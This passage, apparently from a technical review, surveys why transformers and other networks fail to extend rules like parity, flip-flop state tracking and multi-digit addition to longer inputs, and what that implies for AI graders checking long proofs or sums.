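Dilution does not always cause an error. Liu and colleagues point out that a network can give "ignore" symbols no weight, so that only the writes affect the weighted sum. The number of writes then matters more than the length, which may help explain the errors on dense strings. For example, a network might give the latest "write" 30 times as much weight as each older one and output the bit with the greater total weight. With 25 older writes, as in a typical training string, the output is always correct, even if all the older writes hold the opposite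 bit. With 114 older writes, as in a typical dense string, it is wrong whenever at least 73 of them hold the opposite bit, which happens about once in 500 reads if the bits are random.

Liu and colleagues added a training penalty for spreading attention widely. This attention sharpening cut errors by about a factor of ten but didn't eliminate them, partly because sharp attention can focus on the wrong item. In one network, it focused on an early "write" instead of the latest.

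Sharp attention can also drift as the sequence gets longer. Liu and colleagues trained a one-layer network on sequences of 500 inputs, then tested it on a sequence of 834 inputs with only two writes. Early in the sequence, attention was focused on the most recent write, but by the end it had moved almost entirely to recent inputs that held no useful information.

They explain how this can happen with linear positional encodings. The score that position i gives to an earlier position j includes a term c·i·j, where c depends on the trained weights. If c is even slightly positive, then in a long enough text this term outweighs the difference between a "write" and an "ignore", and attention moves to the most recent symbols whatever they contain. If c is slightly negative, attention eventually favors an old "write" over a newer one. The network can work at every length only if c is exactly zero,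 and training on short sequences does little to make it so. *TRA* (2025) hypothesizes more broadly that transformers fail on longer inputs because standard attention puts content and position in conflict.

Across 10,625 trained transformers, the most effective remedy was adding sparse and dense strings to the training data, which left 6 of 25 runs with no detected errors. More data of the original kind, longer training and larger networks helped far less, and sometimes reduced errors on sparse strings while increasing them on dense ones. The result is more encouraging for developers who know which unusual inputs to expect.

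Liu and colleagues also tested several language models, from GPT-2 to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, on a plain-English version of the task. The models were given stories in which Alice turned a light on or off and Bob ate a banana or an apple, and had to complete the sentence "The light is turned". Larger models generally did better, but every model's accuracy fell as the stories got longer. These models are far weaker than current ones, and the experiment can't show that attention was responsible. Liu and colleagues suggest that the same fault causes some of the reasoning errors of large language models, but present this as a hypothesis they had no good way to test.

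### When one symbol reverses the answer

Parity is also difficult because changing any single symbol reverses the answer. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that replacing one symbol in an input of length n changes a transformer's final output by at most a constant divided by n, where the constant depends on the network's weights. For example, evenly spread attention averages over all entries, so one extra toggle changes the average by 0.01 in a log of 100 entries and by 0.0001 in a log of 10,000. As the log grows, the network has to reverse its verdict based on a smaller and smaller difference.

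If the network's output can respond only so steeply, its confidence in the right answer must fall toward chance as the input grows. It could still get every answer right, but by a very small margin. Hahn notes that proving limits on accuracy would probably require solving a major open problem about circuits.

The result also assumes that the network cannot amplify small differences without limit. Real transformers use layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard size and can magnify tiny differences. In 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak used it to construct a transformer that computes parity at every length, but they could not train a transformer to learn such a solution.

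In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) explain this gap between what a transformer can compute and what it learns. They use average sensitivity, which is the number of symbols in an input that would each reverse the answer if changed on its own, averaged over all inputs.

| Question about a string of bits | Average sensitivity, 101 bits | Average sensitivity, 10,001 bits |
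|---|---|---|
| Is the first bit a 1? | 1 | 1 |
| Are most bits 1s? | about 8 | about 80 |
| Is the number of 1s even? | 101 | 10,001 |

They then study the effect of nudging every weight in the network slightly in a random direction. With answers coded as +1 and −1, they prove that for long enough inputs the average squared change in the output is at least about S/n, where S is the average sensitivity and n is the input length. The bound is accurate when the network's vectors are large compared with its depth, as they are in typical language models.

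For the first two questions in the table, S/n shrinks toward zero as the input grows, so the theorem predicts no special difficulty. For parity, S/n is always 1, which is the squared change that would result if every output of +1 or −1 collapsed to 0, a value that favors neither answer. With a smaller nudge, the damage still appears, but only on longer inputs.

Length generalization can fail because training on short strings only has to bring the weights close enough to a correct solution to work on those strings. Hahn and Rofin conclude that on parity, any remaining deviation can be expected to cause failure at some greater length, even if the nearby solution is correct at every length. Transformers do generalize well to longer strings on the majority question. Researchers also try to predict this difference between the two tasks with C-RASP, a small programming language of counting operations.

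Their experiments support the theory at modest lengths. They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and measured how much small random changes to the weights altered the output. For parity, this effect grew steadily with length. For the less sensitive functions, it was orders of magnitude smaller and barely grew. In another experiment, they labelled the 1,024 possible ten-bit strings using random rules, trained networks on some of them, and had the networks predict the rest. The networks' answers were less sensitive than the true rules, which suggests that when several rules fit the training data, the networks tended toward those in which single bits mattered less.

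A grader usually has to reject a proof with even one faulty step, which is easier than computing parity. If a proof contains three faulty steps, repairing one of them leaves the verdict unchanged, whereas with parity every change reverses the answer. Hahn gives a similar example of a string that is valid only if it contains no 0, which a single attention component can check by looking for a 0. In a long proof the grader still has to find the faulty step among many others, so dilution may be a more relevant worry than sensitivity. Some checks do contain parity, however, such as working out whether a statement with many nested negations is true, which requires knowing whether the number of negations is even or odd.

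Hahn and Rofin's theorem has other limits when applied to graders. It describes behavior as inputs grow without bound, not at any particular length. It also applies to transformers in which every position can draw on the whole input, while most large language models let each position draw only on what came before. A preference for less sensitive rules can also be useful. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites later work by Vasudeva and colleagues, who found that lower sensitivity is associated with greater robustness.

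Experiments have given conflicting results on whether transformers can learn parity even at the training length. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Finite State Machines from Transformers*, attribute such conflicts partly to differences in the training task. Liu and colleagues' automaton experiments supplied the correct state after every symbol. Bhattamishra and colleagues had earlier trained networks on only valid strings to predict which symbols could come next. When Adriaensen and Maene repeated this setup with one-layer transformers and strings of 32 symbols, the networks did not fully learn parity even on the training data.

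They also found that, on several simpler rules, the networks scored well on longer strings as long as all of those strings were valid. On random strings, they predicted worse than, or barely better than, a baseline that allowed every symbol. A checker tested mainly on correct outputs could likewise score well by accepting almost everything.

### Do newer architectures still fail?

Ordinary recurrent networks remain reliable on these tasks. In *State Propagation Also Satisfies* (2026), a standard recurrent network trained on parity at length 16 was perfect at length 64 in all five runs. But because these networks train slowly, much recent work has gone into finding designs that keep a running state and can be trained in parallel.

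Linear recurrent networks are the main example. In the simplest version, the state is a single number h, and each symbol x_t multiplies it by a factor A(x_t):

h_t = A(x_t) · h_{t−1}.

For parity, h starts at 1, each toggle multiplies it by −1, and every other entry multiplies it by 1. The final sign of h gives the answer for an input of any length. Like the robot's moves, the multiplications can be grouped in any way, so the network can do them in parallel.

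This only works if the design allows negative factors. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) explains that designs such as Mamba, which multiply each number in the state by its own real-valued factor, need at least one negative factor to solve parity. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) shows that in designs that multiply the state by a matrix, two matrices can reverse a sign together even if neither has the negative eigenvalues to do it alone.

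*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) notes that linear recurrent networks track state better than transformers but do less well when a task requires recalling many details, because they must fit everything into a fixed-size state. A grader needs both abilities, since it may have to follow a changing value and also look up an exact phrase from thousands of words earlier.

Other researchers have kept attention but changed how it handles position. *PaTH Attention* (2025) makes the relation between two positions depend on the content between them, not only on their distance. A one-layer PaTH network with two attention heads solved the flip-flop task almost perfectly, including the sparse and dense strings. So not every design that uses attention has to fail on this task, though even rare errors matter when a check needs many retrievals.

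A network may not apply the right rule reliably after training, even if its design can represent that rule. *The Automaton Underneath* (2026) studied linear recurrent networks that multiply the state by a matrix and then add a term that depends on the current symbol. Tracking the state requires only the multiplication. When training started from weights that solved the task exactly, with the added term set to zero, it made that term grow and destroyed the network's ability to handle longer inputs. Versions without the term stayed stable.

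The researchers then switched off the added term in trained networks of the smallest size that could do each task, without retraining them. This restored exact performance on longer inputs in 18 out of 20 runs, on tasks that included parity and permutations of five objects. Most of these networks had learned the correct rule, but a part of the network that the task didn't need was interfering with it.

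## What do networks learn when the task is arithmetic?

Parity and the flip-flop each isolate one difficulty, while addition combines several. Because the correct method for addition is well known, researchers can compare it with what a trained network does. They have mostly found that networks learn partial rules that work on common sums and fail on unusual ones. Checking a sum is in some ways easier than producing one, because the checker can work out the carries from the claimed answer.

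### Carries that cross the whole number

Number the columns of a sum from the right, starting at 0. If column i holds the digits a_i and b_i, and c_i is the carry coming into it, the school method is

s_i = (a_i + b_i + c_i) mod 10

c_{i+1} = ⌊(a_i + b_i + c_i) / 10⌋

with c_0 = 0. Here "mod 10" keeps the last digit and the brackets mean rounding down. When there are only two numbers to add, the carry is always 0 or 1.

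If the two digits in a column add up to 8 or less, the column sends out a carry of 0, whatever carry it receives. If they add up to 10 or more, it sends out a 1. If they add up to exactly 9, it passes on the carry it received. The carry is therefore a flip-flop that each column sets to 0, sets to 1 or leaves unchanged. For random digits, the probabilities of these three cases are 45%, 45% and 10%.

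A run of columns that add up to 9 can pass a carry across the whole number. For example, 50,000 + 49,999 is 99,999, but 50,001 + 49,999 is 100,000, so changing the last digit of one number changes every digit of the answer. This is awkward for language models, which normally write the leftmost digit first. Random training examples contain few long carries, since only about one random 20-digit sum in 7,000 has five or more columns in a row that add up to 9.

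A shallow transformer can work out each carry by attending to the nearest column to the right that doesn't add up to 9, just as it can attend to the latest "write", so depth is not the obstacle. *Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer with one layer and two attention heads can add numbers whose length grows exponentially with the size of its vectors. The proof assumes that matching digits share a position label.

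Multiplication is harder because each column of the answer adds up many products of digits. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) gives the example of 99 × 99, where 81 + 81 plus a carry of 8 makes 170 in the tens column, and the carry to the next column is 17. For two 20-digit numbers, the middle column adds 20 products and a carry can reach 179. The carry has more possible values as the numbers get longer, so no finite automaton can track it at every length. But if one number always has two digits, the carry never exceeds 17.

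### Partial rules inside trained networks

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, studied how small language models add three-digit numbers. Two of their models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, write one digit at a time. The paper proposes that, for each digit, these models take account of only one column to its right. That is enough unless the column adds up to 9, in which case the rule amounts to a random guess about whether to carry. In 147 + 255, the tens column adds up to 9, so the rule gives a first digit of 3 or 4. The correct answer is 402, because a carry from the units column passes through the tens.

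To test this, Baeumel and colleagues wrote five sets of 100 sums with different carry patterns. Both models had trouble with the first digit of the answer in the two sets where the tens column added up to 9, whether or not a carry passed through it. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read the answer's digits from the models' internal vectors just before the models produced the first digit. The classifiers recovered the units digit less than 24% of the time, which suggests that the models had made little use of it.

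The overall accuracy figures are weaker evidence. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the rule should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time. With no worked example in the prompt, they measured 97.1% for Gemma and 94.6% for Mistral. But their calculation treats all 19 possible column totals as equally likely. With random digits, a total of 9 occurs 10% of the time, so the rule should be right about 95% of the time. Mistral's result still fits the rule, but Gemma's is somewhat higher than the rule should achieve.

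A rule that gets 95% of digits right looks good on short sums, but it would get a 50-digit sum entirely right only about 8% of the time.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied individual neurons in the feedforward layers of transformers, mainly Llama3-8B, on problems such as 226 − 68. They found that many neurons respond to simple patterns. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the answers in that range. Others respond when a number is even or falls in a certain range. Each neuron makes the right answer only slightly more likely, but together they usually make it the top choice. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

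Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce the model's arithmetic. They matched 91% of the most important neurons to simple patterns. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on problems that fit that type's pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell less on other problems. Accuracy did not fall further because several types of neuron contribute to every answer.

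On average, slightly more of these neurons applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but they supported the right answer less strongly. The researchers had expected that the model might fail on problems to which few of the neurons applied. Listing the rules a network has learned would therefore not be enough to predict its mistakes.

These results have two limits. A neuron counted as matching a pattern if they overlapped by more than 60%, so the match could be loose. Llama3-8B also represents every number up to 1,000 as a single token, so the experiments did not involve separate digits or long numbers. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found that models of this kind still process the hundreds, tens and units through partly separate pathways. The two findings may be compatible, since a neuron that responds to a pattern in the tens digits could be both a heuristic and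 part of a digit-by-digit method.

Errors in multiplication also suggest that a model can learn the approximate size of an answer and whether a digit is odd or even (its parity) without learning to produce the digit itself. Bolton and colleagues gave small open models 16,991 multiplication problems. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit still had the correct parity 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. Its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. Llama and Gemma models of similar size did not show the parity pattern, but they were also much less accurate, which makes the comparison difficult.

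### A small network that fails in stages

Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained very small transformers on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so the training data was known exactly, unlike in studies of finished language models. These sums include every combination of two digits and an incoming carry. A network that had learned the column rule would need no other examples to add three-digit numbers.

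The standard network got 92% of the two-digit sums right. But when Shintani wrote the same sums with extra zeros, so that 49+07=056 became 049+007=0056, its accuracy fell to 0.08%. Adding the zero-padded sums to the training data raised accuracy on them to 44%, but accuracy on the original layout fell to 59%.

Networks trained on both layouts still failed on real three-digit sums. In the training answers, the hundreds digit is always 0 or 1 because it is the carry from the tens column. The networks still treated that position as a carry when it should have held a digit from 0 to 9. Shintani then added training examples aimed at each remaining fault and compared the results with those of networks given the same amount of other data.

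| Fault | Test | Accuracy without targeted data | Accuracy with targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar layout | Sums of numbers from 0 to 99, in three-digit layout | 0.08% | 44.3% |
| Hundreds digit treated as a carry | Three-digit sums with a carry into the hundreds | 0.02% | 4.5% |
| Correct upper digits joined to wrong lower digits | Three-digit sums with a carry into the hundreds | 41.6% | 70.0% |
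| Tens digit too low or too high | Three-digit sums with a carry into the thousands | 66.4% | 82.2% |

The rows come from separate experiments with different starting networks, so one row's final accuracy is not the next row's starting accuracy. In the layout experiment, the comparison network received no extra data. The last experiment used a larger, two-layer network.

The order of the stages may depend partly on the order in which Shintani repaired the faults, and networks this small may fail in ways that larger ones do not. Even so, the experiment rules out one common explanation for poor length generalization, that the training data lacked some of the local rules. The data contained every local rule, and the networks still did not apply those rules in a new column.

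Ordinary test sets also have a weakness. If a researcher withholds a random fifth of the two-digit sums, the rest still contain every local rule. Shintani found that a simple program that looks up those rules gets all the withheld sums right. The program fails when the withheld sums are the ones with sustained carries.

### Lining up the digits

With ordinary position numbers, the units digits of two three-digit numbers are at positions 3 and 7. For two 30-digit numbers, they are at positions 30 and 61. A network has to learn which digits belong together, and the distance between them changes with the length of the numbers.

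McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, give the network this information directly through Abacus embeddings, which encode each digit's place within its own number. They write each number with the units digit first, so all units digits receive the same label, all tens digits the next one, and so on. During training, the labels start from a random value between 1 and 100, which serves the same purpose as the random position shifts in the parity experiments.

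Cho and colleagues' position coupling is a similar idea. They pad the numbers to the same length with zeros, reverse only the answer, and give digits with the same place value the same position label across both numbers and the answer. They also start the labels at random values during training.

| Scheme | Longest numbers in training | Result on longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Abacus embeddings | 20 digits | Up to 99% accuracy at 100 digits, with some success up to 120 |
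| Position coupling | 10 digits | Above 95% up to 70 digits |
| Position coupling | 20 digits | Above 95% up to 135 digits |
| Position coupling | 30 digits | Above 95% up to 200 digits |

An answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. The figures for position coupling are medians over several training runs, and those networks' labels limited tests to 200 digits. In another experiment, training on numbers of up to 160 digits extended the range to 500 digits.

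McLeish and colleagues report that their method works up to six times the training length, compared with 2.5 times for the best earlier method. Earlier methods were also unreliable. Depending on the random starting weights, one could be nearly perfect at 100 digits or get nothing right at 90.

Cho and colleagues found attention patterns in a trained one-layer network that closely resemble those in their proof. One attention head gathers the two digits to be added, and the other gathers what is needed to work out the carry. Networks with one to five layers performed about equally well, and those with six did slightly worse. Cho and colleagues suspect this is because deeper networks can learn shortcuts that work only at the training lengths.

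In Shintani's experiments, networks using simplified versions of both aligned-label schemes still got almost none of the sums right in the new layout. This may be because Shintani trained on numbers of only one length, while Cho and colleagues and McLeish and colleagues trained on many lengths.

The schemes have had less success with multiplication. Networks with Abacus embeddings were nearly perfect on numbers of up to 15 digits, but only at lengths within the training range. Position coupling did extend to longer numbers when one factor always had two digits, which keeps the carry small, and the network had at least two layers.

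Networks without the transformer's fixed depth can learn to add much longer numbers. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (Wei, 2026) describes a network that repeatedly applies one small rule to each position and its neighbors until nothing changes. After training on 16-digit sums, it added million-digit numbers without error. The network can take more steps when a carry has further to travel.

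All of these methods require designers to know in advance which parts of the input belong together. Cho and colleagues say they do not yet know how to find suitable labels for tasks without such explicit structure, which include most language tasks. For example, a grader reading a long proof may have to match a step with an assumption made pages earlier, and no one can number the sentences so that every such pair shares a label.

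### Arithmetic without tools in 2025 and 2026

Commercial language models are much larger than these networks, but those tested in 2025 and early 2026 made similar mistakes. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave several models 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. Every model that didn't run code became much less accurate as the numbers got longer.

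In most of the errors, the model had either shifted one number sideways before adding or mishandled a carry, adding one when a column summed to 9 or leaving one out when it summed to 10. These two kinds of error accounted for 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The carrying errors looked largely independent of one another. If a model has a chance p of an error at each borderline column, and a sum has n such columns, the chance of making no carrying errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. About a fifth of columns are borderline, so a 75-digit sum has around 15. An error rate of 1% per borderline column would make about 14% of answers wrong. This formula fit some models well, particularly Gemma 3 27B, but several models were more accurate near the end of the answer than it predicts.

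The way a model splits numbers into tokens also affected its accuracy. GPT-5, which groups digits in threes, was noticeably more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, a pattern that no version of the school method would produce.

Models are weaker at multiplication when they have to answer immediately. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models can multiply three-digit numbers correctly more than 90% of the time without writing out any reasoning, but even the leading models it tested cannot multiply five-digit numbers this way. The results change greatly when models can reason first. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compared GPT-5 at its lowest and highest reasoning settings, counting an answer as correct if its first 15 significant digits were right.

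| GPT-5 setting | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal reasoning | 76.6% | 14.2% |
| Maximal reasoning | 98.4% | 97.8% |

Written steps can also help much smaller networks handle longer problems. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), networks that had a memory tool and learned from step-by-step five-digit examples added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly.

A model that can run programs can avoid most of these problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better in Bie and colleagues' test when it could execute code, and its remaining errors came from not using the code or from miscopying the result. These limits therefore matter most for a grader that must give a verdict immediately, without tools or written working.

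### Checking a sum column by column

Someone adding two numbers has to work out each carry from the columns to its right. Someone checking a sum can read it off the claimed answer. If the digits in a column are 3 and 6 and the answer has a 0 there, the column must have received a carry, because 3 + 6 alone gives 9. In general, the carry that a claimed answer implies for column i is

c_i = (s_i − a_i − b_i) mod 10.

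The sum is correct if each of these implied carries is 0 or 1, the carry for the units column is 0, and every other carry equals the carry out of the column to its right, ⌊(a_{i−1} + b_{i−1} + c_{i−1}) / 10⌋. Adding a column of zeros on the left extends the check to the leading carry.

The claim 4,738 + 2,567 = 7,305 passes.

| | Ten thousands | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
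| First number | 0 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| Second number | 0 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Claimed sum | 0 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Implied carry in | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Carry out | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The carry into each column matches the carry out of the column to its right. Suppose the claimed answer is 7,205. A model that looks only one column ahead could easily make this mistake, because the tens digits add up to 9.

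| | Ten thousands | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 0 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| Second number | 0 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Claimed sum | 0 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Implied carry in | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Carry out | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The tens column produces a carry of 1, but the hundreds digit requires a carry of 0, so the check rejects the sum. An answer of 7,405 would fail sooner, because its hundreds digit requires a carry of 2.

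The extra column matters when the answer has more digits than either number being added. In 738 + 567 = 1,305, the leading 1 implies a carry of 1, which matches the carry out of the hundreds column. If the claimed answer is 305, the missing thousands digit counts as 0, which implies no carry. The hundreds column still produces one, so the check rejects the answer.

Passing the check guarantees a correct sum. The units column has the correct incoming carry, so its digit and outgoing carry are correct. The next column's implied carry has to match that outgoing carry, so that column is correct too, and the same reasoning applies to each column to the left. But a checker doesn't need to work in this order. Each comparison involves only the six digits in two neighboring columns, so a network can make all the comparisons at once, even when a carry crosses a thousand columns.

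Checking sums is a promising candidate for length generalization because a longer sum requires only more comparisons of the same kind. The advantage depends on how the input presents the digits. If it lists them column by column, a checker needs only six neighboring digits at a time. In an ordinary line of text, the matching digits of two n-digit numbers are n + 1 places apart, so the checker first has to find them. A network may fail at this step without labels that align the digits.

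The checker also has to be extremely reliable. A single dropped carry can leave only one inconsistent pair of columns in a very long sum, and a checker that misses that pair accepts a wrong answer. False alarms accumulate as sums get longer, as retrieval errors do in the flip-flop task.

Multiplication has no equally simple column check. In 99 × 99 = 9,801, the hundreds column contains one product, 81, and the answer has an 8 there. Subtracting as before gives (8 − 81) mod 10 = 7, but the carry is 17, so the last digit no longer identifies it. In longer products, the middle columns depend on every digit of both numbers.

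Casting out nines is an old shortcut for checking arithmetic that compares the remainders the numbers leave when divided by 9. It requires adding up all the digits, a form of modular counting that transformers often fail to extend to longer inputs. It also accepts any wrong answer that differs from the right one by a multiple of 9, such as 9,810 for 99 × 99.

### What small language models check instead

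A language model that can add correctly may not use that ability when it checks a sum. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models short word problems with worked solutions and asked whether the solutions were valid. A typical faulty solution stated that 5 + 8 = 16 and then concluded that Jane had 13 apples. The models often detected this kind of error, with average accuracies from about 60% to 99%.

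The models did much worse when the solution repeated the same error, stating that 5 + 8 = 16 and that Jane had 16 apples. Qwen-2.5-1.5B classified only about 12% of such cases correctly, meaning that it both rejected the faulty solution and accepted a sound version of it. Yet all four models got the sums right every time they had to compute them themselves.

Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the problem to attention components that respond when two stated numbers have matching digits. These components are in the lower and middle layers, but the correct result appears clearly only in the higher layers, so the model compares the digits before it has computed that 5 + 8 is 13. When the researchers copied information from layer 22 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B back into layer 1, the model's accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points.

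Comparing the stated numbers is a statistical shortcut. It works as long as mistakes make a solution inconsistent, and it fails when the writer carries a mistake through to the end. The models were small and the sums involved only single digits, so the experiment doesn't establish that larger graders work this way. But a different arrangement of errors was enough to cause the failure without any increase in length, and a test set containing only inconsistent solutions would have missed it.

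## Can we predict which rules carry over to longer inputs?

Researchers found the failures described so far only by testing trained networks. It would be more useful to know before training whether a network is likely to learn a rule in a form that works at every length. Since 2023, researchers have tried to predict this by checking whether they can write the rule as a short program in a restricted language whose instructions match what a transformer does easily. The predictions have held up well on small artificial tasks. It is much harder to predict how long the training inputs have to be.

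### From RASP to C-RASP

In 2021, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced RASP, a programming language in which some instructions correspond to attention and others to the feedforward part of a transformer. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) argued that RASP is too permissive because it allows operations, such as halving a position number, that a transformer can represent but would struggle to learn in a way that works at new lengths. Their restricted version, RASP-L, uses only small whole numbers. A RASP-L program can compare two positions or step to a neighboring one, but it can't do other arithmetic on positions.

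Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs under three conditions. A single transformer must be able to do the task at every length, the task must have a short RASP-L program, and the training data must be varied enough that no shorter program fits it while failing on other inputs. The idea is that training tends to find the shortest program that fits the data. They offer the conjecture as a way to predict behavior and don't claim that the trained weights resemble the program.

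Four of the seven tasks tested had short programs: counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying a string in which no symbol repeats. Networks generalized well on all four. For instance, after training on counting sequences of up to 60 numbers, they were nearly perfect at 150. But when all the training sequences had the same length, the networks didn't generalize at all.

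Zhou and colleagues could not write short programs for the other three tasks: parity, addition and copying a string with repeated symbols. On parity and addition, the networks did no better than chance once inputs were five or more tokens longer than in training. When copying, a network can normally find the next symbol by looking up the one it has just copied, but if that symbol occurs several times, the network must track its exact position in the string.

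This evidence is limited because failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses the counting language C-RASP, whose exact definition makes it possible to prove that a rule has no program in that language.

### Two rules that have programs

A C-RASP program is a list of lines, each of which computes a value at every position i in the input string. Some lines compute a yes or no by checking which symbol is at position i, combining earlier answers with "and" or "not", or comparing two numbers. Other lines compute a number by counting the positions up to i where an earlier answer was yes, or by adding or subtracting earlier numbers. The program's final answer is the value of the last yes-or-no line at the end of the string.

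The rule "more a's than b's" takes three lines:

1. A(i) = the number of positions up to i that hold an a
2. B(i) = the number of positions up to i that hold a b
3. Accept if A(i) > B(i)

Nothing in this program depends on the length of the string. A transformer can run it by spreading its attention evenly and comparing the two shares.

The second program checks whether at least one violation has occurred. Suppose a door's log contains the entries L for "lock", U for "unlock" and O for "open", and the door must never open immediately after someone locks it. The program is:

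1. P(i) = yes if position i − 1 holds an L
2. V(i) = yes if position i holds an O and P(i) is yes
3. C(i) = the number of positions up to i at which V is yes
4. Reject if C(i) ≥ 1

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | U | O | L | U | O | L | O | U |
| Previous entry is L | no | no | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Violation here | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
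| Violations so far | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The program rejects this log because of step 7. Huang and colleagues give a program of the same form for strings that contain an a followed directly by a b. Its first line uses information about position, which their version of C-RASP allows in two forms. A program can look a fixed distance back or use a position's place in a repeating cycle, such as whether the position is odd or even.

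Checking a proof for faulty steps has the same overall form, but the program works only if it can also recognize each violation. Suppose the log has a fourth entry, "nothing", and the rule is that the door must never open while it is locked. The latest L or U could be any distance back. Counting the violations is as easy as before, but recognizing one now requires a flip-flop, which no C-RASP program can implement.

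### Why parity and the flip-flop have none

Huang and colleagues proved that neither parity nor the flip-flop has a C-RASP program. For parity, the main reason appears in a log that contains only toggles. As the log gets longer, each count eventually either stays constant or changes by the same amount with every entry. A comparison between two such counts can change a few times before it settles. Any later lines that depend on it then settle too, and so does the program's verdict, but the correct answer for parity keeps changing with every toggle.

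Using odd and even positions solves this special case because, in a log of only toggles, the position equals the count. This fails in general because, if enough empty entries separate the toggles, every toggle falls at the same point in whatever cycle the program uses, and its position gives no information about the count.

The flip-flop fails for a different reason. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) worked out exactly which finite automata have C-RASP programs when the network has no positional encoding. They showed that an automaton has no such program if two blocks of input have different effects, repeating either block adds nothing, and further input can turn each effect into the other. "Write 0" and "write 1" are such a pair, and so are "lock" and "unlock".

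The robot in the corridor fails this test as well. RRR takes it to the right-hand wall from any of the four cells, and LLL takes it to the left-hand wall. Repeating either block changes nothing, and each overrides the other. If a move into a wall instead counts as an error that invalidates the whole log, the rule does have a program, which checks that the number of R's minus the number of L's stays between 0 and 3 by counting the steps at which it doesn't. The difference is that no later entry can undo an error. For a checker, a rule that makes mistakes permanent can be easier to extend to longer inputs than one that lets later steps overwrite them.

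A third limit concerns exact comparison. Any network in the class that Huang and colleagues studied needs at most a fixed multiple of log N bits of information about the first half of a 2N-symbol input to process the second half. Checking whether the two halves are identical requires all of the first half, so no network in this class can do it at every length. A grader would face this problem if it had to confirm that a long quotation matched its source word for word.

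### What the guarantee assumes

Huang and colleagues also proved that an idealized learner will generalize on every rule that has a C-RASP program. For each length n, the learner considers all transformers that can read up to n symbols and that give the right answer on every input of up to n/2 symbols. It then picks one whose complexity R is almost as low as possible:

R(T_n) ≤ 1/n + the lowest R that any of these transformers can achieve.

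R adds up the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and a penalty for long-distance attention that depends only on position. The learner considers only transformers whose internal computation stays the same when the whole input starts at a different position.

The theorem is that once n exceeds some length N₀, the chosen transformer is right on all inputs of up to n symbols, including the longer half that was absent from its training data. The proof works by elimination. If the rule has a program, then some transformer of fixed complexity follows it at every length, so the learner never has to choose anything much more complex. Only finitely many algorithms fall below that level of complexity. Each wrong one fails at some finite length, and the learner can no longer choose it once the training inputs reach that length.

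Ordinary training differs from this because it uses a sample of inputs instead of all of them, doesn't find the simplest solution that fits, and doesn't include the complexity penalty. Huang and colleagues point out that the usual random starting weights tend to keep the long-distance part of the penalty small, so the assumption isn't arbitrary. But the theorem doesn't specify how large N₀ is. It also covers only networks with learned position vectors or none, and extending it to the other encodings in use remains an open problem.

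The theorem gives less information about rules that have no program. Huang and colleagues show that any sequence of solutions for adding n-digit numbers must use ever more layers, heads or precision, or ever larger weights, as n grows. This result applies to ordinary digit strings, and adding labels that line up the digits or letting the network write intermediate steps changes the task.

### How well the predictions hold up

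Huang and colleagues tested eight algorithmic tasks and 17 languages that finite automata can recognize. They had found programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. They trained networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and measured accuracy at lengths from 101 to 150. As predicted, the networks generalized on the 13 languages with programs and failed on the other four. Results on the algorithmic tasks also matched the predictions. However, the researchers chose each network's settings by its performance up to length 100, so inputs longer than those used in training influenced the networks' designs.

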